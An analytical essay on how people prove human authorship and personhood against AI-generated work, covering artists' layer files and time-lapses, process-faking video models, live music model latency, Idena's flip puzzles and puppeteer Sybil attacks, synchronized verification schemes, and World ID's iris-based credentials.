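In August 2023 the Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi sold a booklet of drawings at Comiket, a comics fair in Tokyo. The style differed from his usual one, and people on X accused him of using AI. He answered with a three-minute video of the source file and its layers, according to Anime News Network (2023). Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) treats the layers as proof that he drew the pictures by hand.

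Layers are decent evidence that a person drew a picture, because digital artists usually keep outlines, colours and shading on separate layers, whereas an image generator typically produces one flat picture. But a cheat can trace a generated picture on one layer and colour it on others, so the file has real layers even though the design is copied.

Other artists have offered time-lapses, which many drawing programs can record automatically. Niche Gamer's *Artist defends themself from false AI art accusations* reports that an artist called Flamma posted one with an explanation of the process.

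Evidence that an artist made a picture doesn't always show that they made everything in it. Sean Dove, a freelancer who drew an image for the video game Fortnite, revealed his layers one at a time after players accused him of using AI. Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025) accepts that the piece is his. But Dove had taken the background clocks from Google Images, and conceded that one of them might have been AI-generated.

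Accusations of using AI are now routine for artists. Benn Jordan, in *Not Everything is AI Art*, says every video on his YouTube channel in the last couple of years has drawn complaints about AI artwork. May (2026), in *The Square Enix AI fiasco*, advises artists to keep their sketches and drafts, because these may be the only proof that a human made the work. This is sensible advice, but an artist who kept no drafts may still have made the work without AI.

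### Generating the process from the finished picture

A cheat who has only a finished picture can now generate a video of how someone might have painted it. Even early versions often fooled people, though under easy conditions. In *Painting Many Pasts* (2020), 158 people compared real and synthetic time-lapses of the central part of a painting and judged the synthetic one more realistic 45% of the time.

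Later systems handle whole pictures. Inverse Painting repeatedly chooses an area, such as the sky, and fills it in. ProcessPainter (2024) can start from a text description or a finished image, though it produces only eight frames. AnimatePainter (2025) needs no recordings of real artists. It makes its own training videos by removing computer-generated strokes from a picture, starting with the detailed areas. PaintsUndo, released in 2024 for anime-style art, generates the canvas at any chosen stage of completion. A user of the Escape Motions artists' forum complained that its output looked like a slideshow, whereas a real time-lapse shows the lines going down one by one.

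Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loomis Painter*, got much closer to real recordings. They collected 737 drawing and painting tutorials from YouTube, edited out the hands and brushes, and trained a video generator on the reversed footage. The model starts with the finished picture and removes detail until the canvas is blank. Playing its output backwards gives a painting video that ends on the finished picture.

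Seventeen professional artists, art students and teachers rated 30-second videos of six artworks from 1 to 5, without seeing the versions side by side.

| Quality | PaintsUndo | Loomis Painter | Real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent strokes | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Sensible order of layers | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Overall realism | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

For one of the six, a sketch, the generated video scored higher for realism than the real one (4.3 against 4.1). The comparison puts PaintsUndo at a disadvantage, because it wasn't built for pencil portraits or landscapes. The raters weren't asked to pick out fakes, so the scores don't give a detection rate. Still, if a real recording averages only 4.3 for realism, a suspicious viewer could hardly be sure it was real.

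The same group's next system, described in *Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes* (Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets the user control the order of work. One stage predicts a map of where and when the canvas changes, on a scale of 1,000 time steps, and the other turns that map into a video. A user can make a mountain appear, for example, while everything else stays still. The measured results come from maps taken from real recordings of the same paintings, which a cheat wouldn't have, but the system can also predict a map from a finished picture alone.

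A short time-lapse that shows only the canvas is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its last frame will match the finished picture even if it is fake, because these models start from that picture. An early date on the file doesn't prove much either, because a cheat can generate the picture and the time-lapse on the same afternoon, before anyone asks for evidence.

Longer recordings are still harder to fake this way. Both recent systems produce 81 frames at a time, while a 40-minute recording at 30 frames a second has 72,000. The generated videos also leave out hands and tools. But Pobitzer and colleagues chose to remove these from the training videos, so their absence is little evidence of what a video generator could learn. The editing missed the shadows of hands, so some generated pencil drawings have dark patches towards the bottom right. A forger could fix that by editing the training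 videos more carefully.

An artist's mistakes and changes of mind may be more informative. Someone working out a picture might move a figure's arm twice or paint over a tree. Painters in tutorials usually know what they are going to paint, so models trained on tutorials probably make few such changes. Keystroke researchers look for the same kind of evidence in deleted sentences. But some honest artists plan on paper first and then paint without hesitation.

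### Drawing what the audience asks for

A livestream lets viewers watch the work as it is made, and their requests turn it into a challenge-response test. If a viewer asks an artist who is drawing a fox to give it a hat, a video prepared in advance won't show the hat. The requests have to come from people the artist doesn't control, since a cheat could have friends ask for something already in the recording.

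The slowness of video generation only partly protects the test. A person may take several minutes to draw a hat, so viewers can't impose a tight deadline. The fastest version of Loomis Painter needs 37 seconds on a data-centre graphics card to generate its 81 frames, which is far too slow for a conversation, but a cheat could chat while editing the picture with an image generator and producing new footage. It would be harder to keep hours of close-up footage consistent, with a hand and a pencil in view.

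The easier way to cheat is to copy a machine-made design by hand from a second screen, the visual equivalent of transcription. If a viewer asks for a hat, the artist can generate one and copy that too. Viewers who see the hand and the paper learn that a person can draw and is drawing now, but not where the composition came from. Filming the whole desk would make the second screen harder to hide, but would not expose a design the artist had memorised.

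Unexpected questions about the design would help more than requests for extra objects, for the same reasons as in an oral exam. Artists also use reference pictures legitimately, so finding one isn't enough to show cheating unless the rules say which references are allowed.

A stream can at least show who started a picture first. Kotaku describes a fan artist who was painting on Twitch, a streaming site, when a viewer fed the unfinished picture to an AI generator, posted the result and demanded credit. The viewer pointed out that the artist had posted five or six hours later. Posting times alone would have suggested that the viewer's picture came first, but the stream showed that the artist's version was already under way.

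### How quickly music models respond

Delay matters more in music than in drawing, because a late note is a mistake. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a live music model as one that generates sound at least as fast as the sound plays, works continuously from past output and the user's input, and responds to that input quickly. The control delay is the time between a change in the input and its effect on the music. The team's first open model, Magenta RealTime, generated music in two-second chunks, so a change in the input could not affect the music until the next chunk.

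Magenta, a Google team that builds AI instruments, released a successor, Magenta RealTime 2, in June 2026. It runs on a laptop and generates audio 40 milliseconds at a time. Players can control it from a keyboard, with a total delay of about 200 milliseconds. The table compares this delay with what musicians tolerate.

| Situation | Delay |
|---|---|
| Hearing one's own percussion instrument | 10 ms is acceptable, 20 ms significantly worse |
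| Hearing other players | 20–30 ms, or up to 40 ms in one experiment |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | about 200 ms |
| Magenta RealTime | about 3 s |

The percussion figures come from an experiment cited in *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (2025). For playing together, *On the relation between the fields of Networked Music Performances, Ubiquitous Music* gives a delay limit of 20 to 30 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel 8 to 10 metres. *Producing Liveness* (2021), a study of folk clubs that moved online, cites a threshold of 25 milliseconds. In *Real time in different spacetime*, Adams (2026) cites the experiment in which 11 pairs of musicians stayed together at delays of up to 40 milliseconds, and notes that the limit varies with the music and the players' experience.

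Magenta's model has a delay of 200 milliseconds, so playing it is like hearing one's own instrument from almost 70 metres away. Magenta found direct control of the drums infeasible at that delay. But a livestream performer could hide the lag from viewers by delaying the picture to match the sound.

Control delay is much less of a problem for a machine that accompanies someone, because it can predict what that person will do. Human musicians also predict. *The groove hypothesis* explains that sound takes time to travel and muscles take time to respond, so players in an ensemble must start moving before they hear each other.

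*LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) presents an accompanist that works this way. It divides time into frames of 93 milliseconds. While one frame plays, the model computes the next, using only the audio it received before the current frame began. This takes 44 milliseconds on average on a gaming graphics card, so the sound is ready on time. In a small listening test, people rated how well the accompanist's parts fitted the music at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the real parts and 2.2 for an earlier system. Its sound quality scored only 2.6, against 3.9, so listeners would probably notice the poor sound before any problem with the timing.

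A musician might try to expose such a machine by stopping suddenly or changing key without warning. LiveBand's design allows it to react after 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the earliest, and until then it would carry on as before. But a person needs around 0.2 seconds to recognise a silence, so a human partner would also play a wrong note or two. A delay this short therefore doesn't distinguish the machine from a person, and the surprise instead tests whether the partner recovers sensibly.

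### Composing, improvising and performing

A violinist can flawlessly play a piece composed by a machine, so a live concert is strong evidence that a human performed the music but no evidence that a human composed it. This is also true when a violinist plays Bach, but in that case the programme names the composer.

Drafts would be the natural evidence that someone composed a piece, but as with painting, software can now work backwards from the finished piece. To train their models, Google's researchers used existing programs to separate recordings into vocals, bass, drums and other parts, and to transcribe about 71,000 hours of audio into notes. Someone with a generated song could use such programs to produce the separate tracks and written notes a composer would have, though probably not convincing earlier versions.

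Improvising combines composition and performance. If the audience supplies a theme, the musician can't have prepared the whole piece. Machines can also improvise, so the sound alone doesn't prove human authorship. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026) mentions Jam_Bot, which improvises freely with a human but depends on training and rules made for a particular artist. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that models trained by trial and error to play along can drift into coherent but repetitive music, and that a further kind of training reduces this repetition.

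A person who is visibly playing could still be relaying a machine's choices. The tutorial also describes ReaLchords, which generates chords that adapt to a live player. A pianist could follow these chords from a tablet without seeming odd, since many musicians read from tablets. A fast melody would be much harder to relay than a chord every few seconds. An improvised solo on a theme from the audience, played on an acoustic instrument with no screen or earpiece, is therefore fairly good evidence that the player is making musical choices. Some of the phrases may still come from practice, including practice with a machine.

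Electronic instruments make it harder to say who is performing. In one mode of Magenta RealTime 2, the player holds down the notes and the model determines when each one sounds. The player can also leave other notes unspecified, and the model may add harmonies and embellishments. Unlike Milli Vanilli, the player does affect the sound, and the audience can hear the music follow the player's fingers on the keyboard. But they can't tell from watching how much of the music the player chose.

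### Rules for human-made work

Platforms that exclude AI art have to decide what evidence they will accept. The Reddit community r/Art banned a user it accused of passing off AI art, and *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reports a move against it by the artists' portfolio site. A post on the Escape Motions forum predicts that websites will award seals to human-made pictures, first by running a detector on the finished image and later, more accurately, by examining the layers. These checks would catch people who upload a generator's output unchanged, but someone who traced a generated design carefully enough would still get a seal.

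A platform that wanted to exclude copied designs would have to ask about them separately and collect different evidence. A recording of the hand supports the claim that a person drew the picture, while early sketches and an interview are relevant to who designed it. Dove's clocks would need a separate entry.

In response to the lip-syncing scandals, legislators in New York, New Jersey and many other American states introduced bills that would have required tickets and posters to say when performers would mime, with stiff fines for concealing it. The bills covered one checkable fact about the concert and let audiences decide whether they cared, which many of the young fans apparently didn't. But a label about the concert wouldn't have revealed who sang on Milli Vanilli's record, which the public didn't learn until the producer admitted it.

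## Verification events held everywhere at once

A person can't be in two places at once. Most live tests don't use this fact, because people can take them at any time and under as many names as they like.

Suppose a service gives an account to anyone who passes a 15-minute video check, and each account lasts 30 days. One person who took checks for eight hours a day could maintain 960 accounts. If the service checked everybody in the same 15 minutes, that person could maintain only one. Synchronised events are therefore one way to provide proof of personhood, which gives each human one credential, usually without revealing who they are.

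### Pseudonym parties

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed in-person verification events called pseudonym parties. Ford (2020) details the procedure in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*. People gather in a room or a cordoned-off area before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. Everyone then leaves one at a time, and an organiser scans one QR code per person. Each code stands for a token, an anonymous digital credential that only its holder can use. Nobody can go back in to have a second code scanned.

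The organisers publish the list of tokens afterwards, and anyone who was there can compare its length with the size of the crowd. Nobody shows a document or gives a name, and attendees may wear masks. The tokens expire at the next party, which might be a week or a year later.

Parties in different cities have to close their doors at the same moment, so that no one could earn two tokens even by traveling instantly. The drawback is that an event held at noon in one place happens at 3 a.m. in another. Ford suggests varying the hour from one event to the next, or dividing the world into three regions of about eight time zones each, though a few determined people near the regions' borders could then collect two tokens. People who have to work during the event are a harder problem. Ford would let them register in advance and carry a tracking device that proves they were at work and not at a party.

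A machine can't attend without a convincing body, but dishonest organisers could invent a party, fake the video of it and award themselves thousands of tokens. To prevent this, Ford proposes a secret lottery that sends volunteers from other places to attend as witnesses and publish what they saw. The organisers wouldn't know which strangers were witnesses, so they would have to bribe nearly all of them.

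It is harder to stop someone from paying people to attend and hand over their tokens. Ford's solution is a private booth where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only the attendee knows which is real, so they can sell a fake and keep the real one. This protects votes, because the buyer can't see whether a particular vote counted. It wouldn't protect a token that pays its holder an income, since the buyer would notice when no money arrived. Ford says the booth's design is unfinished.

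### Idena's two-minute test

*Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed basing a cryptocurrency on people instead of computing power or wealth. Idena, a blockchain (a shared ledger that its members' computers maintain) launched in August 2019, is built on the same principle but moved the verification event online. According to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman), all members log in at the same moment every one to three weeks and have two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. Members who pass can earn cryptocurrency, and established members can vote on the network's rules.

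A flip shows four pictures in two different orders, and the member has to pick the order that tells a story. One example goes from flour to dough to a frying pan to pancakes. Members make the flips from random pairs of words. Idena encrypts the flips until the session starts, so nobody can solve them in advance. Newcomers need an invitation from an existing member, and Idena warns them that they could fail if they arrive even one minute late. The session starts at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo.

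Two minutes for six flips allows 20 seconds each, so someone who needs only 10 seconds per flip could run two accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes alone, that few people can manage two accounts and almost nobody can manage three. Idena calls its accounts "semi-unique".

The puzzles also have to keep machines out. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) collected 11,674 flips from about 30 of the network's early sessions. Members had answered 95.3% of them correctly. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models scored 85.2%. GPT-4 Turbo worked from a separate program's written descriptions of the pictures rather than the pictures themselves.

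If a solver gets each flip right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least five correct answers out of six is

*p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*).

Idena applies its pass marks to a member's record over time. According to Plesner and colleagues, "Verified" status requires 75% correct answers, and "Human" status requires 92% over at least 24 flips. A member needs five correct answers out of six to meet the 75% mark in one session, and 23 out of 24 to meet the 92% mark after the minimum number of flips.

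| Solver | Accuracy per flip | At least 5 of 6 | At least 23 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.3% | 97% | 69% |
| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 60% | 2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 11% | under 0.001% |

The stricter mark works well against these models, although nearly a third of average members must wait until they have a longer record. But an account needs only Verified status to vote, and both GPT-4 Turbo and the combination of models score above 75%.

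The human accuracy figure is somewhat inflated because the "correct" answer to a flip is the one most members chose, and Plesner and colleagues discarded flips on which members didn't agree. One commenter in the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* tried the sample flips and found them "really hard".

The machine figures are out of date because all the models were released in 2024 or earlier. There seem to be no published scores for newer models, which would probably do much better. Solving a flip only requires choosing between left and right, so it involves none of the precise clicking that GPT-5 struggled with in CAPTCHAs. The deadline also does little to stop a program, which can work on all six flips at once and use the full two minutes for each.

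### Renting people

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report that bots did not succeed in creating fake accounts on Idena between its launch and May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its currency, so this claim deserves more caution than the paper's unflattering findings. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) report in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that programs of the time solved flips with 60 to 76% accuracy. At 76%, a program would get at least five flips right in 56% of sessions, so the puzzles can't have been the only obstacle. The shortage of invitations and the need to keep passing sessions probably also helped keep bots out.

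Even without bots, the network stopped being a network of independent individuals. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same wallet at the same time, which suggested that one party held the secret keys controlling every account in the group. Modified copies of Idena's software then appeared that hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. One Russian operator admitted to the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the test for payment in local currency. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers.

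By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and about 48% of rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

Puppeteering was very profitable. An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per session, with a median of $14, for roughly 15 minutes of work including preparation. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly income in Indonesia and Russia, the two countries where they confirmed puppeteering, at $0.72 and $2.18, which is 18 cents and 55 cents for 15 minutes.

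One Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. At the median reward, the accounts would have brought in almost $20,000 per session, while paying 1,400 people the Indonesian rate would have cost about $250. The operator also had to recruit people and run computers, and nobody knows what the workers received. Elsewhere, the paper puts the work at 30 minutes, which would double the wage bill to about $500 but hardly change the profit.

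Idena had tried to prevent the sale of accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw only by destroying the account. A buyer couldn't trust a seller who still knew the key, because the seller could take the money and leave the buyer with nothing. But this did little to stop puppeteers, who often held the keys from the beginning and needed only to hire people for the test.

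At the appointed time, a different living person answered the puzzles for nearly every account, so in one sense the test worked. But the puppeteers controlled the accounts. They carried out a Sybil attack with real humans, relaying Idena's puzzles to them and using the answers to run hundreds of accounts each.

Not every group of accounts was exploitative. Members had to keep a computer running to earn all their rewards, and some knowingly paid an operator to do it for them. These arrangements look the same as exploitative ones in the ledger, so the 40% measures how concentrated control was, not how many people had been duped. At the other extreme, one operator's photograph showed children taking the test, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought they were playing a game.

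Ford warned in 2020 that an attacker could hire people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to attend Idena's online sessions, sending a different person each time. In-person meetings make this more expensive, because the attacker has to hire people near the venue rather than wherever wages are lowest, but they don't prevent it. Encointer, another scheme, has small groups meet at random places at the same time, and Ford notes that an attacker could hire people for that through an errand service such as TaskRabbit.

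An online event could in theory check where each person is, but Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) explain why this is difficult. Software can estimate a device's location from how quickly it responds to signals sent from known places. These responses must arrive within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to solve a puzzle. The measurement can therefore show that a device is nearby while the person answering the puzzle is on another continent.

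After the crisis in May 2022, Idena abandoned the goal of equal rewards by making them depend partly on how much currency a member had locked up. According to Human Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)*, the service, which collects evidence that its users are human, stopped offering its Idena credential in January 2026.

### Conversations in pairs

*BitPeople* (2022), a proposal by Johan Nygren, replaces the puzzles with conversation. Everyone on Earth who wants a credential joins a video call at the same moment. The system pairs people at random, and each person checks that the other is human. Each pair must stay together for the full 15 minutes. The credential is valid for a month and can't be linked to the next month's.

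Requiring participants to stay on the call is meant to stop anyone from attending twice, but it works only while the conversation takes a person's full attention. If a video model can handle most of the small talk, one person could supervise several calls and step in when a partner asks something awkward. If the model needs no supervision, attention would no longer limit how many calls one person could attend.

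Machine accounts don't have to pass every time to persist, if the ones that pass can bring in replacements. Suppose that *N* machine accounts attend an event and a share *p* of them pass. Each account that passes earns one invitation, and admitting a newcomer takes *c* invitations. The *pN* survivors can then admit *pN/c* new machine accounts, so the number attending the next event is

*N*′ = *pN* + *pN/c* = *pN*(*c* + 1)/*c*.

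The machine population holds steady or grows if *p*(*c* + 1)/*c* ≥ 1, which means

*p* ≥ *c*/(*c* + 1).

If three invitations admit one newcomer, machines can sustain their numbers once they pass verification 75% of the time. If one invitation is enough, the threshold falls to 50%. Requiring more invitations pushes the threshold towards 100%, but makes it harder for honest newcomers to join.

Tavus's video model convinced 48% of people that it was human in one-minute calls. With that pass rate and *c* = 3, each event would shrink the machine population to 64% of its previous size, so 1,000 machine accounts would fall to 262 after three events. The model would probably pass less often over fifteen minutes than over one.

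But this calculation assumes that a human judges every machine. In a system of random pairs, some machines will meet each other, and if one attacker runs both, both will pass. Let *f* be the attacker's share of all accounts and *q* the pass rate against human partners. The overall pass rate is then about

*p* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*.

With *q* = 48%, the machines reach 75% only when they make up 52% of the network, when the attacker already has a majority. With *q* = 70%, they reach it with only 17% of the network. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn a shrinking group of fake accounts into a growing one.

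The same flaw helps attackers who hire people. On the web page *Secure, Scalable Proof-of-Stake Blockchains*, which also contains his notes on proof of personhood, Ford models an attacker who collects a basic income from each fake account and uses the profit to hire more people. If members must attend only half of the events to keep their accounts, the attacker can pay for half the attendance and collect the full income. In a network that starts with 10,000 honest users paired at random, this attacker takes over in 44 events, which is less than four years at one event a month.

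Requiring attendance at every event slows the takeover. The attacker then profits only when fake accounts meet each other, since nobody has to turn up for those calls. Larger groups make this much rarer. If a tenth of accounts are fake, a fake account has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a fake partner, but only a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in a group of ten with nine other fakes. Ford's model assumes that the checks are error-free and that hired people cost as much as a basic income, though Idena's puppeteers could pay far less.

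Idena makes it harder for machines to join through invitations by reserving invitations for high scorers. In one announcement, Idena said Verified accounts needed a total score of at least 98.27% to earn an invitation. A machine that solves 85% of flips could keep its Verified status but would almost never qualify to invite another machine.

Other projects still plan to use recurring sessions. In June 2026, Polkadot's *Proof of Personhood* described a full credential for users of its blockchain network. The credential combines a biometric scan with regular online sessions in which members vouch for one another. Polkadot had not yet decided how often to hold the sessions.

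### The Human Challenge Oracle

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, try to prove that repeated live tests make fake accounts expensive. They divide time into windows, and an account counts as active in a window only if someone solves a short challenge for it. Their design rests on four properties:

1. Human advantage: within the deadline, people usually solve the challenge and machines rarely do.
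2. Identity binding: each answer is valid for only one account, one window and one challenge.
3. Real time: the system rejects late answers.
4. Limited throughput: one person can solve at most τ challenges per window, where τ is a constant.

Each person can solve at most τ challenges, and each answer keeps only one account active, so an attacker with *m* people can maintain at most *m*τ accounts. Maintaining *s* accounts therefore takes at least *s*/τ people, a minimum that grows in proportion to *s*. Maleki and colleagues contrast this with computing power, which an attacker can buy once and keep using.

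The value of τ depends heavily on the timetable. In a pilot study by Maleki and colleagues, people matched a distorted image in about six seconds. At that rate, one person could solve about 600 challenges in an hour-long window if the challenges arrived at different times. τ is close to one only if everybody has to answer at almost the same moment, as on Idena. Maleki and colleagues attribute the limit to human attention, but it also requires synchronisation.

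The proof has a more serious gap. It counts only human answers, because Maleki and colleagues treat the machines' successes as negligible. But machines can attempt as many challenges as the attacker has accounts. If a machine succeeds with probability *e* and people handle *m*τ of the accounts, the expected number of active accounts is

*m*τ + *e*(*s* − *m*τ).

With no people, this is *es*. An attacker who wants 1,000 active accounts and has a machine that succeeds 1% of the time can register 100,000 accounts and hire nobody. The claimed limit of *m*τ is approximately right only when *es* is small compared with *m*τ. If registration is free, the attacker can exceed that limit at any fixed success rate above zero by registering more accounts.

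The table shows the effect on an attacker with 10,000 accounts, assuming τ = 1. The last column gives the number of people needed to keep every account active if a person can take over with a new challenge whenever the machine fails.

| Machine success rate | Active without any people | People needed to keep all active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| 18% | 1,800 | 8,200 |
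| 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 |

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. For any fixed machine success rate *e* below 100%, keeping all *s* accounts active takes about (1 − *e*)*s*/τ people, which still grows in proportion to *s*. But fewer people are needed per account as machines improve, and an attacker willing to lose some accounts needs none. Allowing several attempts per window helps the attacker further, because a machine that succeeds 18% of the time will pass at least once in five attempts 63% of the time.

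The 12% and 18% in the table come from the pilot, in which 30 people each attempted 20 challenges of each of four types. The researchers gave the same challenges to publicly available models that process text and images, but did not name them.

| Challenge | People who succeeded | Average time | Models that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 s | 12% | 18.4 s |
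| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 11.8 s | 18% | 22.1 s |
| Speak or move as asked | 100% | 8.1 s | about 0% | not given |
| Follow a moving target | 95% | 14.5 s | about 0% | not given |

Success rates of 12% and 18% are substantial. Slow responses caused some of the failures, and faster models would fix that. The near-zero scores are even weaker evidence, because a model that handles only text and images can't read a phrase aloud. Voice models in 2026 can do so in about a second. Maleki and colleagues call the results illustrative and acknowledge not testing custom-built attacks or combinations of people and machines.

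The proposal is to change the type of challenge whenever machines catch up. The argument holds if there is at least one suitable type in each window, but somebody has to notice that the old type has failed before attackers exploit it. The pilot also shows that if honest users had only one attempt at the reasoning problem, 15% of them would lose their active status for that window.

### What an extra account costs

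Even if the theorem held exactly, a cost that grows with the number of accounts would not necessarily deter attackers. Suppose each extra account costs *w* per event and brings in *v*. An attacker with *s* accounts makes a profit of *s*(*v* − *w*), so if *v* is greater than *w*, each additional hire increases the profit. Idena's puppeteers faced this kind of cost, but it did not stop them because the reward was usually many times the wage.

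*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging such schemes by what an attacker pays for a second, third or *n*th account. Ideally, the first account would be free and each additional one would be infinitely expensive. On Idena, a second account cost between 18 and 55 cents in wages per session.

Cutting the reward below the wage would remove the profit, but it would also give honest members less reason to show up every few weeks. It wouldn't deter someone who wanted votes instead of money. Siddarth and colleagues reported 4,012 validated accounts on Idena in 2020. Hiring 4,013 people to outvote them would have cost about $2,200 per session at the Russian rate. The attacker would first have had to collect enough invitations and pass enough sessions to gain voting rights, which would have taken time but not much more money.

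A pseudonym party with a private booth protects better against people who hire attendees, since a hired attendee can keep the real token and vote as they please. On Idena, many of the people taking the test never had the key to their account, and some may not have known they had a vote.

Limiting each person to one credential also doesn't establish who writes what is posted under it, because a token holder can let a language model run the account. Ford accepts this, and would even let accounts without tokens stay on social networks, as long as the networks don't count their likes and votes.

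## World ID and other credentials issued after one check

Synchronised events require people to be verified again every few weeks. The alternative is to verify a person once, with stronger evidence than a website could demand at every login, and give them a digital credential to present afterwards. A driving licence works this way, since an examiner watches the driver once and the police later check only the card.

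A licence also shows the driver's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue for a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. It has to meet two requirements:

1. Credential limits: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
2. Unlinkable pseudonymity: the holder appears to each service under a different pseudonym. The issuer can't trace what they do, and services can't connect their accounts, even if everyone shares their records.

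An anonymous forum could then allow one account per holder, and a banned user who tried to return would have the same pseudonym. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so if a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, someone who qualifies for all five can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues still favour having several issuers, because a single one would have too much power.

### Proving something without showing it

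The holder of such a credential presents it using a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right half the time, so her chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. Ben ends up convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

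This is a challenge-response test, but it shows that the responder knows a secret, not that the responder is human. With a credential, the secret is a long random number called a private key, and the holder's phone answers the challenges. To avoid exchanging messages for each challenge, the phone derives the challenges from a hash function, whose output it can't control, and sends all the answers at once. The answers show the website that the visitor knows a key belonging to someone on the list of verified people, but not whose key it is.

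A proof that revealed nothing else would let the same person sign up twice. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues the best-known credential of this kind, World ID. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* explains how an earlier version prevented repeat use. The app supplies its own ID and the name of an action, such as opening an account, which together form a context *c*. The phone combines this with the private key *k* to produce a tag called a nullifier:

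*n* = H(*k*, *c*),

where H is a hash function. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone used a genuine key and calculated *n* correctly. The same person always gets the same nullifier in one context, so the app can refuse repeats. In another context they get a different nullifier, and nobody without the key can connect the two.

The context determines when a nullifier repeats. Ethereum IPTF, which documents privacy methods for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a service that allows one session per person per day. The service includes the date in the context, so a second login on the same day repeats the nullifier, but a login the next day doesn't. Services that shared a context could link their visitors, and people could get around the limit if the context were too narrow.

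Version 4 of World ID, released in April 2026, replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Owners can now change their keys and recover a lost account. But if the nullifier depends on the key, an owner who changes keys looks like a new user. Ethereum IPTF describes a solution that bases the nullifier on a permanent number inside the credential. A committee of servers helps calculate the nullifier without seeing that number. The code in Worldcoin's *World ID Protocol* includes servers for this kind of calculation, so World appears to use a similar method.

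### How the Orb checks an eye

To get a full World ID, a person has to visit an Orb, a spherical device with cameras built by the company Tools for Humanity. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, which reproduces part of World's white paper, the original device uses a wide-angle camera to find the eyes and a moving mirror to point a telephoto camera at each iris. It photographs each iris in near-infrared light because brown eyes reflect little visible light.

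Other sensors check that the eye belongs to a living person. One camera measures depth, which a printed photograph lacks, and another measures heat. The Orb also lights the eye at three infrared wavelengths, since a fake may not reflect them as a real eye does. Programs inside the device combine these signals to accept or reject the scan. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* adds that a human operator is present at the scanning location.

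The white paper points out that fooling World ID is easier than unlocking a stolen phone. A phone thief has to imitate one particular owner, but someone seeking an extra World ID only has to look different from everybody already enrolled, so any invented iris will do if the sensors accept it. The scheme therefore depends heavily on detecting fakes, and the white paper's account of the sensors gives no figures for how often the sensors catch them.

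### Comparing one iris with 18 million

The Orb turns the picture of the iris into a string of digits called an iris code, 12,800 digits long according to Annett, Keagle and Giordano, in *The Orb's Eye*. Two scans of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the light and the angle vary. Iris recognition software therefore measures the share of digits that differ:

*d* = digits that differ / digits compared.

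Binary codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If *d* between a newcomer's code and any enrolled code falls below a threshold, the system treats the newcomer as a repeat visitor.

The comparison has to be extraordinarily accurate because it runs against everyone. If a fraction *f* of comparisons between different people produce a false match, an honest newcomer joining *N* others is wrongly turned away with probability

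1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

World has about 18 million verified users, and each newcomer has to be compared with all of them. A false match rate of one in a million would be fine for a phone that recognises one owner, but at World it would produce an average of 18 false matches per newcomer and turn away almost everyone. To reject fewer than 1% of honest people, the rate has to be below about one in 1.8 billion, or one in 800 billion if eight billion people were enrolled. This is why World said in March 2026 that unlocking a phone with your face doesn't confirm uniqueness.

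### What World keeps

Tools for Humanity states that the Orb deletes its images after the check and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's phone. The system has to keep the iris codes in some form, because it compares each new user's code with them.

World protects the codes with multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any one server seeing the data. In a simplified version with two servers, the Orb hides a 0 by sending both servers the same random digit, and hides a 1 by sending them different digits. Each server sees only a random digit, but the two can still work out *d* by exchanging scrambled intermediate results. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system* reports that World moved its codes to such a system in 2024 and deleted the old database.

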